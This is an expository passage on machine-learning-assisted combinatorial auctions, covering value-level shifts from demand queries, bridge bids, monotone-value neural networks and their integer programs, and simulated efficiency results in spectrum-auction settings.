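When a bidder's answers don't fix the level of its values, the training procedure determines that level. Designers often penalise large weights to keep the network simple, which also lowers its predictions. Soumalias and colleagues prove this for an example in which a bidder values ten copies of an item at 94. The trained model's prediction for all ten never exceeds the highest total price the bidder accepted. If the price never went above 5 per copy, the prediction is at most 50.

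The same researchers measured the shift with two scores, R² and a shift-corrected R². R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse model. The shift-corrected version first subtracts each set's own average from the predictions and the true values. The table gives averages for ten national bidders in the Canadian-style setting. "Chosen bundles" are those the bidder would buy at random prices.

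| Answers used for training | Random bundles: R² | Random bundles: shift-corrected | Chosen bundles: R² | Chosen bundles: shift-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 demand | 0.24 | 0.83 | −3.07 | 0.76 |
| 40 demand, 20 value | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 60 value | 0.73 | 0.74 | −10.07 | 0.20 |

A model trained only on answers to demand queries predicts the relative values of the chosen bundles well but their absolute values badly. Replacing 20 demand queries with value queries removes most of this error. Value queries about random bundles aren't enough on their own, because they rarely include the bundles the bidder would buy.

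The shift was small in two of the other three simulated settings, where models trained only on demand answers had almost the same scores for chosen bundles with and without the correction. Revenue in the hybrid auction, which uses both query types, was 70% and 79% of the highest total value in those two settings, compared with 56% and 28% in the two with a large shift. Four settings are too few to establish a pattern, but strong competition should reduce the shift by pushing prices closer to bidders' values.

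### Why the next prices survive the shift

The auctioneer's price changes depend only on which bundles the models predict bidders will buy. Adding a constant to all of a bidder's values, including the value of winning nothing, does not change these predictions, so it does not change the prices. Soumalias and colleagues conclude that learning values up to a constant shift is enough for this step.

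When the empty bundle is fixed at zero, however, the shift can change whether the model predicts that the bidder will buy anything, though not which non-empty bundle it ranks highest. Suppose the auctioneer has only the bar owner's first two answers, and the model assigns 7 to the pool table, 6 to the microphones and 9 to the pair. Each value is 3 too high. If both items cost 5, the model predicts that she will buy the pool table, but she will buy nothing. Asking her what she would buy at those prices corrects the error, since her answer shows that neither item is worth more than 5 to her.

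These errors may slightly reduce efficiency. When Soumalias and colleagues chose network hyperparameters by the shift-corrected score instead of ordinary R², their auction was, to their surprise, less efficient in every setting, by up to 1.2 percentage points. One possible reason is that the corrected score does not measure errors in predicting when bidders stop buying.

### When accepted prices compete with stated values

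The level matters much more when the auctioneer chooses the winners. In the hybrid auction, the highest price at which a bidder has chosen a bundle counts as their bid for it until they state a value. The bid is zero for any bundle they have neither chosen nor valued.

Soumalias and colleagues call the result the bundle's "inferred value". They describe it as the highest lower bound that the auctioneer can deduce "without assuming monotonicity", but combining answers can give a higher one. The bar owner chose both items at a total price of 2, so the pair's inferred value is 2, but we deduced from her first two answers that the pair is worth at least 4. Using zero for bundles the bidder never chose also assumes that no bundle has a negative value. If the bar owner must keep the piano and it alone is worth −2 to her, its inferred value is still 0.

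Because accepted prices can be far below true values, one more demand query can make the outcome much worse. Soumalias and colleagues give an example with two items. Bidder 1 values item 1 at 400 and item 2 at 2, and gains nothing extra from having both. Bidder 2 values item 1 at 1.1 and has no use for item 2.

| Price of item 1, item 2 | Bidder 1 chooses | Bidder 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | item 1 | item 1 |
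| 1.2, 1 | item 1 | nothing |
| 401, 1 | item 2 | nothing |

After two queries, the auctioneer gives item 1 to bidder 1, for an inferred total of 1.2. This is the efficient allocation, worth 400. The third query adds a bid of 1 from bidder 1 for item 2. Giving item 2 to bidder 1 and item 1 to bidder 2 now has an inferred total of 2, so the auctioneer switches to that allocation. It is worth only 3.1, so the efficiency loss rises from zero to more than 99%. Combining the answers doesn't help here, because they still show only that item 1 is worth at least 1.2 to bidder 1.

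By changing the numbers, we can bring the loss as close to 100% as we like. Smaller drops in efficiency also appear in simulations. In one setting, the ordinary clock auction was less efficient on average after 100 rounds than after five. Extra demand queries can't cause such a drop if bidders also state their true values for every bundle they have chosen. In an auction that uses only value queries, extra queries never reduce efficiency if bidders are truthful, because every bid equals the true value.

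### Adding value queries and the bridge bid

Demand queries alone may never produce a bid for the right bundle, which is one reason to add value queries. In another example from Soumalias and colleagues, ten identical copies are on sale. Bidder 1 values any positive number of copies at 100, while bidder 2 values x copies at 9x + x²/25. The efficient allocation gives one copy to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a total value of 184.24. But bidder 2 wants all ten copies if each costs less than 9.4 and none if each costs more. Bidder 2 never asks for nine at any price, so the auctioneer can't get a total above 100, or about 54% of the maximum.

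This doesn't contradict the uniqueness result of Chambers and Echenique, which assumes a separate price for every item. Identical copies share one price, so the auctioneer can't charge more for the tenth copy than for the other nine. Even with answers at every possible price, all we know about bidder 2's value for nine copies is that it is at most 84.6. A single value query reveals the true value, 84.24.

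Introducing value queries can cause the same kind of drop in efficiency as an extra demand query. In the two-item example, the auctioneer still has the efficient allocation after the second demand query. If it then asks bidder 1 for the value of item 2 and bidder 2 for the value of item 1, they truthfully report 2 and 1.1. These values add up to 3.1, which exceeds the accepted price of 1.2 for a bundle worth 400, so the auctioneer again switches to an allocation that loses more than 99% of the achievable value.

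To prevent this, Soumalias and colleagues begin the value queries with a "bridge bid", in which each bidder states a value for the bundle they would receive if the auction ended after the last demand query. In the example, bidder 1 reports 400 for item 1, and the alternative worth 3.1 can no longer win.

Suppose the allocation chosen after the demand queries has a true total value of B. The bridge bids raise its inferred total to B. Another allocation's inferred total can rise only if it shares some of the same bundles, and it rises by no more than the chosen allocation's does, so the chosen allocation still wins. The auctioneer will later replace it only with an allocation whose inferred total is at least B. If bidders are truthful, inferred totals never exceed true totals, so the replacement is also worth at least B.

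Efficiency can't fall below the guaranteed level, but it can still fall between later rounds. Suppose B is 400, and the auctioneer switches to an allocation with an inferred total of 410 and a true total of 500. The inferred total can be lower than the true one because some of the bids may still be accepted prices. If the auctioneer then finds another allocation whose inferred and true totals are both 420, it switches again, and the true total falls by 80.

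In the Canadian-style setting, starting the value queries without a bridge bid reduced average efficiency by 7.3 percentage points. The first value query increased the inferred total by more than 70% while the true total fell. The auction needed 20 value queries to recover, although its final efficiency was similar to that with the bridge bid. In the other settings, prices were closer to bidders' values and the drop was smaller. An auctioneer can't observe true efficiency in a real auction, so it wouldn't know whether efficiency had recovered.

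The bridge bid also depends on a common zero point. Suppose the phone company earns $58 million with licence A and $50 million without it, and a rival values the licence at $20 million. At a price of $9 million, only the rival wants the licence, and its bridge bid raises its inferred value to $20 million. If the auctioneer then asks the company what the licence is worth and the company reports its total earnings of $58 million, the company wins and the efficiency loss is 60%. The company's demand answers were correct because they depended only on the $8 million difference between its earnings with and without the licence. The auctioneer could still catch the mistake by comparing the two kinds of answer, because if winning nothing is worth zero, a company that refuses the licence at $9 million can't value it at $58 million.

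## Neural networks that are monotone and normalised by construction

A model trained on a few dozen answers can easily predict that adding an item lowers a bundle's value. With 98 items, there are about 1.6 × 10^31 ways to add one item to a bundle, so the auctioneer can't check each one. Weissteiner and colleagues restrict the network's weights and biases so that every permitted setting gives a monotone and normalised function.

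### How an MVNN computes a value

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function called an activation. For a bundle x, written as a string of zeros and ones, an MVNN with K − 1 hidden layers computes

z⁰ = x

zᵏ = φ(Wᵏzᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ) for k = 1, …, K − 1

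M(x) = Wᴷzᴷ⁻¹

where Wᵏ holds the weights of layer k and bᵏ its biases. The activation is

φ(z) = min(t, max(0, z)).

This "bounded ReLU" outputs 0 for negative inputs, returns inputs between 0 and the cap t unchanged, and outputs t for anything higher. A plain network uses the ordinary ReLU, max(0, z), which has no cap. In an MVNN, every weight must be at least 0 and every bias at most 0.

We can prove monotonicity one layer at a time. If A ⊆ B, every entry of the input for B is at least as large as the matching entry for A. Non-negative weights preserve this order in each neuron's weighted sum, the bias is the same for both bundles, and φ never falls as its input rises. Every neuron in the first layer therefore outputs at least as much for B as for A. The same reasoning applies to each later layer and to the final weighted sum, so M(A) ≤ M(B).

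The network is normalised, meaning that it assigns the empty bundle a value of 0. For this bundle, the first layer receives only zeros, so each neuron's sum is just its bias. The bias is at most 0, so φ outputs 0. The next layer therefore also receives only zeros, and the final sum is 0.

The proof of monotonicity doesn't use the signs of the biases, and the proof of normalisation doesn't use the signs of the weights, so a designer can keep either property without the other. The designer can give the empty bundle a fixed non-zero value by adding a constant to the output, or learn that value from the data by making the constant trainable and letting the biases be positive.

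The sign restrictions are sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity. The formula x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) equals the larger of x₁ and x₂, so it is monotone despite the negative weight on x₁.

A training step can push a weight below zero. In the version that worked best for Weissteiner and colleagues, the program resets negative weights and positive biases to zero before each use of the network, and again after the last training step. Another version stores an unrestricted number for each weight and uses its absolute value.

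### The three-item table as a network

A single hidden layer of four neurons, with t = 1, reproduces the three-item table exactly:

M(x) = φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₃) + φ(x₁ + x₃ − 1) + φ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

| Bundle | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ(x₃) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ(x₁ + x₃ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
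| φ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The cap makes items 1 and 2 substitutes because the neuron still outputs 1 when both items bring the sum x₁ + x₂ to 2. The bias of −1 makes items 1 and 3 complements because φ(x₁ + x₃ − 1) stays at 0 until the bidder has both. The last neuron responds only to the full set, so item 2 is worth 1 to a bidder who already holds items 1 and 3, although it is worth nothing to a bidder who holds only item 1.

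One neuron is also enough to describe a single-minded bidder. If the bidder wants a particular set of k items, the neuron adds up those k inputs and has a bias of −(k − 1), so it outputs 1 only for bundles that contain the whole set. The output weight is the bidder's value for the set.

### Why the activation needs a cap

Both proofs would still work with the ordinary ReLU, but the network could no longer represent substitutes. Weissteiner and colleagues attribute this to convexity. Adding convex, increasing functions with non-negative weights, or applying one to another, always gives a convex function, so these networks can represent only convex functions.

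Convexity alone doesn't rule out substitutes, because the larger of x₁ and x₂ is a convex function that treats the two items as substitutes, so the argument must also follow an item's marginal value through the network. Adding an item raises a first-layer neuron's sum by the same amount whatever else the bundle contains, but in a larger bundle the sum starts from a higher level. Since the ReLU is flat below zero and rises steadily above it, the item adds at least as much to the neuron's output as it would in a smaller bundle. The next layer combines these increases with non-negative weights, so the same holds in every later layer, including the output. An item's marginal value can therefore never fall as the bundle grows. In the table, item 2 adds 1 to the empty bundle and nothing to item 1, so no ReLU network with these sign restrictions can fit those values.

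The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a popular activation function that is bounded and increasing. But its output is always positive, so the network can't give the empty bundle a value of exactly zero unless every output weight is zero. With an output weight of 10 and a bias of 0, a single sigmoid neuron gives the empty bundle a value of 5. Lowering the bias to −5 reduces this to about 0.07.

A designer could fix that by subtracting the prediction for the empty bundle from every prediction. The sigmoid's curvature is a more serious problem, because the integer program for winner determination requires piecewise linear functions. A bounded, non-decreasing piecewise linear function that isn't constant must have at least two kinks. The bounded ReLU has exactly two, and more kinks would make the integer program larger.

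Weissteiner and colleagues suggest simulating bidders with randomly weighted MVNNs, and note that a lower cap tends to produce more substitutes and a higher cap more complements.

### Fitting any monotone and normalised value function

Weissteiner and colleagues prove that an MVNN can represent every monotone and normalised value function exactly. Their proof builds the network directly from the values.

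List all 2^m bundles in order of increasing value as B₁, B₂, and so on, starting with the empty bundle, and let wₗ be the value of Bₗ. Then

v(x) = Σₗ (wₗ₊₁ − wₗ) · [none of B₁, …, Bₗ contains x]

where l runs from 1 to 2^m − 1 and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. To see why this works, suppose x is the bundle Bₖ. For l ≥ k, the bracket is 0, because Bₖ contains itself. For l < k, monotonicity ensures that no bundle with a strictly lower value contains x, so the bracket is 1 wherever the step matters. Ties cause no trouble, since the step between two equal values is zero. The remaining steps add up to wₖ, the value of x.

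Two hidden layers can compute the brackets:

- In the first layer, neuron j counts the items in x that are missing from Bⱼ. The cap of 1 turns this count into a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether x has any item that Bⱼ lacks.
- In the second layer, neuron l adds the first l of these answers and subtracts l − 1. The result is 1 only if all l answers are yes.

The output weights are the differences wₗ₊₁ − wₗ, which are non-negative because the bundles are in increasing order of value. All other weights are 0 or 1 and no bias is positive, so the network is an MVNN.

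The construction uses 2^m − 1 neurons in each of its two hidden layers for m items. For the three-item table, that is 14 neurons in total, although four are enough to represent it. For 98 items, it is about 3 × 10^29 neurons per layer. But an auctioneer with answers for q bundles needs to fit only those bundles. If the answers are consistent with monotonicity and normalisation, the same construction fits them with q neurons per hidden layer, so 100 such answers never require more than two layers of 100 neurons. Weissteiner and colleagues searched only among networks with at most 64 neurons in total.

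The construction also assigns values to the bundles that the auctioneer hasn't asked about. If the bidder has valued the full set, each of these bundles gets the lowest reported value of any bundle that contains it, which is exactly the upper bound from bound propagation. When Ana had reported 1 for item 1, 3 for items 1 and 3, and 4 for the full set, the network would be

U(x) = φ(z₁) + 2φ(z₁ + z₂ − 1) + φ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2)

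with z₁ = φ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), z₂ = φ(x₂ + x₃) and z₃ = φ(x₂). It values item 3 alone at 3 and item 2 alone at 4, the same upper bounds as before.

### Optimistic estimates

An auctioneer that always asks about the allocation with the highest predicted value may keep returning to similar allocations and miss a better one. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* proposes an auction called BOCA, which replaces each prediction with an optimistic estimate. This makes the auctioneer more likely to ask about a bundle whose value is very uncertain.

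U is the highest monotone estimate that fits the answers. But it works poorly for choosing the next question, because it often jumps when a bundle gains one item and then stays flat. For Ana, adding item 2 to item 1 raises U from 1 to 4, the value of the full set. The auctioneer would tend to propose bundles it had already asked about plus a single item, since U is almost as high for these as for much larger bundles, and they leave more items for the other bidders.

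BOCA therefore trains two MVNNs for each bidder, one for the prediction and one for a more moderate upper estimate. Four forces shape the upper estimate during training:

- It must match the values the bidder has reported.
- An upward push raises it elsewhere, and this push weakens as the estimate moves further above the prediction.
- A penalty discourages it from exceeding U.
- Another penalty discourages it from falling below the prediction.

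The program applies the last three at random points, most of which contain fractions of items. A designer can strengthen the upward push to increase exploration.

A more common method is to add a margin to the prediction in proportion to its uncertainty, but this can violate monotonicity. The auctioneer is certain about a bundle the bidder has valued but may be unsure about smaller bundles inside it. Suppose the model predicts that item 3 alone is worth 2 to Ana, with a margin of 1.5. The upper estimate is then 3.5, although she has reported a value of only 3 for items 1 and 3 together. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* proves that if every function under consideration is monotone, a proper upper estimate must be monotone too. Training the upper estimate as an MVNN guarantees this.

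Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several MVNNs from different starting weights and see how much they disagree. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, use ten networks to choose which course schedules to compare. A language model given the student's written preferences then makes each comparison on the student's behalf. The average of the ten predictions is monotone and normalised, because each prediction is. In an auction, however, the winner determination problem for this average involves ten times as many neurons per bidder as it would for a single network.

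### Choosing the starting weights

The usual way of drawing random initial weights fails for MVNNs. In a plain network, positive and negative weights roughly cancel, so a neuron's sum stays moderate even if it has many inputs. MVNNs have no negative weights to offset the positive ones, so the sum can grow large when a neuron has many inputs.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and its output is capped at 1. The usual rule scales the initial weights by one over the square root of the number of inputs, so we might draw them uniformly between 0 and 0.2. The weighted sum is then about 10, far above the cap. Almost every neuron outputs 1 for any bundle, and small changes to its weights don't change that output, so training can't start. In BOCA's tests, this happened with just 64 neurons per layer.

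Drawing the weights between 0 and 0.02 brings the average sum down to 1, but the sums then have a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so all the neurons start out nearly identical. No single scale gives both a small average and enough variation, because shrinking the weights reduces both.

BOCA solves this by drawing most weights from a narrow range and a few from a much wider one. If 96% of the weights were zero and the rest lay evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average sum would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 0.57. The actual rule makes the small weights slightly positive, because weights of exactly zero can trap training in a bad solution. It also adjusts both ranges to the width of the layer, so the average and variation of the sum stay the same at any width.

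### Solving the winner determination problem

Because an MVNN is piecewise linear, an integer program can find the allocation with the highest total predicted value. The program has a variable for each bidder-item pair, which is 1 if the bidder gets the item and 0 otherwise, and constraints that prevent any item from going to more than one bidder. Each bidder's variables are the inputs to that bidder's network.

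The remaining constraints describe the neurons. Let o be a neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, let l and u be the lowest and highest values that o can take, and let z be the output. Weissteiner and colleagues used eight constraints for each neuron, and BOCA needs only four:

z ≤ αt

z ≤ o − l(1 − α)

z ≥ βt

z ≥ o + (t − u)β

The variables α and β can each be 0 or 1, and their values determine which part of the activation applies:

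| α | β | What the constraints imply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | o is at most 0, and z = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | o lies between 0 and t, and z = o |
| 1 | 1 | o is at least t, and z = t |
| 0 | 1 | Impossible, since z can't be both at most 0 and at least t |

The program then maximises the sum of all the networks' outputs. One of the sizes considered for BOCA has ten bidders, 98 items and two layers of 20 neurons per bidder. At that size, the program has 980 variables for the allocation, 800 for the neurons and 1,600 neuron constraints.

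The bounds l and u affect how quickly a solver finishes. Solvers usually begin by letting α and β take fractional values, and loose bounds make the resulting estimates too high to rule out many allocations. Tight bounds are hard to find in a plain network. Suppose two neurons both output x₁, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0, but if we know only that each output lies between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

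Monotonicity removes this difficulty. Since no weight is negative, every neuron's sum is largest for the full set of items and smallest for the empty bundle. The auctioneer can therefore find the exact bounds by running the network on these two bundles.

Exact bounds also show which variables are unnecessary. In the four-neuron network for the three-item table, x₃ never goes below 0 or above the cap, so its neuron needs neither α nor β. The sum x₁ + x₂ never goes below 0, so its neuron needs only β. The other two sums never exceed the cap, so their neurons need only α, which leaves three of the original eight variables.

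We can simplify the program further because the auctioneer is maximising. With non-negative weights, raising a neuron's output never lowers the total, so the solver can always choose the highest output that the constraints allow. We can therefore replace β and the constraints that keep z from being too low with the single condition z ≥ 0. The example then needs only two variables for its neurons, both for the thresholds that create complements, because the caps that create substitutes need none. This simplification would fail with negative weights, because the solver could raise the total by understating a neuron's output.

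BOCA also allows a direct connection from each item to the output, with a non-negative weight. These connections capture the additive part of a bidder's values and require no extra variables.

Winner determination with MVNNs can still be hard, because one neuron can represent a single-minded bidder and the problem is already NP-complete when each bidder submits one bid. Weissteiner and colleagues therefore let the solver stop once it had proved its solution was within 1% of the best, or after 300 seconds. In their tests, it solved the programs for MVNNs faster than those for plain networks.

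### Several copies of an item

An MVNN can treat identical copies as separate items, but it then has to learn that they are interchangeable. If there are two copies of each of 30 items, a bundle with one copy of every item has 2^30 different descriptions, more than a billion, and the network can give these descriptions different values.

Soumalias and colleagues solve this with the rescaled copy counts described earlier, which give each item a single input regardless of how many copies are on sale. For example, a bidder who needs at least three of ten copies has the value function φ(x − 2), where x is the number of copies the bidder receives. The integer program is also smaller, because each bidder's allocation in the example with 30 items needs 30 integer variables instead of 60 binary ones.

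The proof that these networks can represent every monotone and normalised value function needs a third hidden layer. When there is only one copy of each item, one neuron can count the items in one bundle that another bundle lacks. When there are several copies, a surplus of one item could cancel a shortage of another in the neuron's sum, so an extra layer first compares the items one at a time. Soumalias and colleagues leave open whether two hidden layers would be enough. Their experiments used at most 30 neurons per layer.

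### Penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them

For bidders whose values are almost monotone, Weissteiner and colleagues suggest a "soft-MVNN". Negative weights are possible, but the training procedure adds a penalty to the prediction error:

λ Σ max(0, −w)

The sum runs over all weights w, and the designer chooses the strength λ. A weight of −0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3λ, so training keeps it only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that. The designer can penalise positive biases in the same way, or keep forbidding them, in which case the network is still normalised.

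With even one negative weight, the full set may no longer maximise every neuron, so the simple method for finding bounds can fail. The four constraints still describe the neurons correctly, but the auctioneer needs another way to find l and u, and the bounds will often be looser.

### Other ways to build monotone networks

Researchers had built monotone networks long before MVNNs, but mostly for prediction, which does not require searching for the best input. In *Monotonic Networks* (1998), Sill arranges increasing linear functions in groups, takes the largest value in each group and outputs the smallest of these. Weissteiner and colleagues object that the design is shallow and not normalised.

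It is still very expressive on bundles. With one function per group, the smallest of 4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), 1 + 4(x₂ + x₃), 3 + 4x₂ and 4 equals Ana's upper bound U for all eight bundles, including 0 for the empty one. In general, q answers need at most q + 1 such functions. An integer program can represent the minimum without extra binary variables by requiring the predicted value to be no higher than any of these functions. A disadvantage is that each training example usually adjusts only the linear function that determines the output.

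*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You and colleagues, 2017) builds networks from small lookup tables and interpolates between the entries. The three-item table could be one of these, with twelve inequalities to keep it monotone. A table for 20 items would need about a million entries, so each table can cover only a few inputs. Weissteiner and colleagues know of no practical integer program for this design. They also rule out *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Wehenkel and Louppe, 2019), which integrates a network whose output is always positive. The integral must increase, but turning it into an integer program would make the winner determination problem too large to solve.

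In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Liu and colleagues train a network without restricting the signs of its weights, use an integer program to check whether it is monotone and, if it isn't, train it again with a stronger penalty on violations. The network can use negative weights wherever they don't break monotonicity, and winner determination is no harder than for a plain network. But the auctioneer has to train new models throughout the auction, at least 150 with ten bidders and 15 rounds of questions, and each may need several attempts.

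More recent designs get by without a capped activation. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, keep non-negative weights but combine the ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, z). In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto show that ReLU networks can also be monotone with non-positive weights, because two reversals of the order cancel out. Both methods can represent items 1 and 2 as substitutes:

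1 + min(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) = φ(x₁ + x₂)

These equalities hold for every bundle. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) instead limits how quickly the output can change. If adding an item never lowers the output by more than λ, then adding λ times the number of items in the bundle makes the output monotone.

An integer program can represent all three designs if their activation functions are piecewise linear. None of them automatically assigns the empty bundle a value of zero, but a designer can ensure this by subtracting the network's prediction for the empty bundle from its prediction for every bundle.

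### How large a monotone network may have to be

Sign restrictions can require a much larger network. Suppose 64 identical licences are on sale and a bidder can use them only in pairs, where each pair is worth 1. An MVNN can represent the value of x licences as φ(x − 1) + φ(x − 3) + … + φ(x − 63), which uses 32 neurons.

No MVNN with fewer than 32 neurons can represent this value function, however many layers it has. As the number of licences rises, a neuron's sum never falls, so it passes 0 at most once and the cap at most once. Each neuron therefore adds at most two kinks to the graph of the value function. The graph alternates between flat and rising stretches and needs at least 63 kinks, but 31 neurons can produce at most 62.

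A plain network needs only 18 neurons. Its first layer computes the distance between x and 32, the second computes the distance between that result and 16, and the next four do the same with 8, 4, 2 and 1. The final result is 1 if x is even and 0 if it is odd, which is enough to round x down to a whole number of pairs. Each of the six layers uses two neurons to compute the distance and one to pass x along. With 1,024 licences, a plain network needs 30 neurons and an MVNN needs 512.

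With many different items, the gap can be exponential. In *Size and Depth of Monotone Neural Networks* (2022), Mikulincer and Reichman study networks whose neurons switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They prove that small unrestricted networks can compute some monotone functions that networks with non-negative weights need exponentially many neurons even to approximate.

These results are about matching a bidder's value for every bundle, exactly or nearly. An MVNN can always fit q consistent answers with q neurons per layer, so a hundred neurons per layer are enough for a hundred answers. But if a bidder's values follow a pattern like the pairs of licences, a small MVNN may fit all the answers and still predict the values of other bundles badly.

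## What the experiments show about models with and without the constraints

A network without the constraints can predict that a bidder would pay more for one item than for that item and another together. Such a prediction can't determine who wins, but it can lead the auctioneer to choose a worse question to ask next.

Suppose two bidders compete for items A and B. Bidder 1 has reported a value of 8 for the pair, and bidder 2 has reported 3 for B. A plain network trained on bidder 1's answers predicts 10 for A alone, so giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 appears to be worth 13. The reverse allocation, which the auctioneer has never asked about, has a predicted total of 12. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the higher predicted total and asks bidder 1 about A.

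Bidder 1 reported 8 for the pair, so if its values are monotone, A can't be worth more than 8 to it, and this allocation can't be worth more than 11. An MVNN that fits that report can't predict more than 8 for A either. The reverse allocation then has the highest predicted total, and the auctioneer asks about it.

The plain network's mistake is temporary. If bidder 1 answers that A is worth 4, the auctioneer retrains the network and will probably try the reverse allocation in the next round. But the auctioneer has few rounds for such corrections. In the tests by Weissteiner and colleagues, each bidder answered 40 random questions and then four per round until the total reached 100. In each round, three of the four questions came from allocations that left out one of the bidders, so the auctioneer could try only 15 allocations that included everyone.

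Searching for the best allocation also makes overestimates more likely to affect the outcome. With 98 items and ten bidders, there are about 10^102 feasible allocations. The auctioneer picks the one with the highest predicted total value, which will often be one that the models overestimate. Monotonicity limits some of these errors, but an MVNN can still predict that A is worth 8 to bidder 1 when its true value is 1.

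A plain network may also predict that an item makes every bundle worse. Suppose the networks predict that a third item, C, would lower the value of any bundle by 1 for both bidders. The predicted-best allocation then leaves C unsold, so the auctioneer asks only about bundles without it. Bidders can win only bundles they have valued, so C may remain unsold at the end of the auction even if it would have added 2 to the value of bidder 1's bundle. If bidders' values are monotone, the auctioneer loses nothing by adding C to a bundle it asks about, because C can't lower the bundle's value.

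With plain networks, the auctioneer could avoid this problem by requiring every proposed allocation to assign all the items. That rule also relies on monotonicity, but applies it in the winner determination problem instead of the network. MVNNs don't remove the problem completely. If they predict that C adds no value for any bidder, allocations with and without C tie, and the solver may return one that leaves C unassigned.

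### The simulated auctions

Weissteiner and colleagues didn't count these errors. They measured how well each kind of network predicted values and how much efficiency the resulting auctions lost. Their bidders came from the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, a program that Weiss, Lubin and Seuken released in 2017. It generates complete value functions, so researchers can compute the efficient allocation and compare it with the auction's result. The suite includes four settings:

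| Setting | Items | Bidders | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Synergy Value Model (GSVM) | 18 | 7 | Items interact only in pairs |
| Local Synergy Value Model (LSVM) | 18 | 6 | Nearby licences are complements |
| Single-Region Value Model (SRVM) | 29 | 7 | Modelled on large British 4G auctions |
| Multi-Region Value Model (MRVM) | 98 | 10 | Modelled on Canada's 2014 auction |

SRVM has 29 items, but they are copies of only three different licences, which makes it easier than a setting with 29 distinct items. MRVM is the largest and most realistic setting.

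### How well the networks predict

To test prediction, Weissteiner and colleagues trained networks on 10 to 300 randomly chosen bundles, tested them on about 210,000 others, and averaged the results over 30 simulated auctions. An automatic search, limited to 12 hours, chose the network size and training settings separately for MVNNs and plain networks. The table gives some of the R² scores, where 1 is perfect.

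| Setting and bidder | Answers | MVNN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM, national | 20 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GSVM, national | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSVM, national | 50 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| LSVM, national | 100 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| SRVM, national | 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| MRVM, local | 10 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| MRVM, local | 100 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| MRVM, local | 300 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The MVNN usually predicts better than the plain network, often by a wide margin. But with only ten answers from a local bidder in MRVM, both networks do slightly worse than always predicting the average. With 300 answers, the plain network has learned most of the pattern from the data. The constraints help most between 10 and 300 answers, which includes the case of an auctioneer who can ask each bidder 100 questions.

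Weissteiner and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how well the networks ranked bundles. It is 1 if a model orders every pair of bundles correctly and 0 if it orders as many pairs wrongly as correctly. After ten answers from a national bidder, the plain network scored slightly higher than the MVNN in LSVM (0.71 against 0.69) and in MRVM (0.41 against 0.37). With more answers, the MVNN scored higher in both.

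Bound propagation is unlikely to explain the improvement in MRVM, because with 98 items a random test bundle almost never contains a training bundle or lies inside one. A more likely explanation is that a plain network can fit a hundred answers by giving some items negative effects, which the bidder's values don't have and an MVNN can't represent.

The networks the search selected support this explanation. For two of the four bidder types in SRVM, the best plain network trained on 100 answers had a single neuron, making it a linear formula with a floor or a ceiling. The corresponding MVNNs had three layers of 20 neurons. An MVNN for SRVM's national bidder also fitted its training answers exactly, whereas the plain network selected for the same task missed some. According to Weissteiner and colleagues, a closer fit would have made the plain network's predictions for other bundles even worse.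 Without the constraints, the search had to prevent overfitting by keeping the network small or stopping it from fitting the data closely.

### How much value the auctions lose

Weissteiner and colleagues then used both kinds of network in the value-query auction of Brero and colleagues, with 100 questions per bidder. They also tested two alternatives. One was an auction proposed by Weissteiner, Wendler and colleagues in 2022, which uses Fourier transforms to write a value function as a weighted sum of standard patterns. It assumes that only a few of the weights matter and does not use monotonicity. The other chose all the questions at random. The table shows the average efficiency loss over 50 simulated auctions in each setting.

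| Setting | MVNN | Plain network | Fourier | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.77% | 30.34% |
| LSVM | 0.70% | 2.91% | 1.54% | 31.73% |
| SRVM | 0.23% | 1.13% | 0.72% | 28.56% |
| MRVM | 8.16% | 9.05% | 10.37% | 48.79% |

The MVNN reduced the loss by about three quarters in LSVM, by four fifths in SRVM, and by only about a tenth in MRVM, although its R² scores in MRVM were much higher. All three reductions were statistically significant at the 1% level. In GSVM, the auctioneer found the efficient allocation every time with either network, after at most 56 questions per bidder.

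Using any reasonable model to choose the questions reduced the loss far more than making that model monotone. In MRVM, replacing random questions with ones chosen by a plain network cut the loss by almost 40 percentage points, and switching from the plain network to the MVNN cut it by another 0.9 points.

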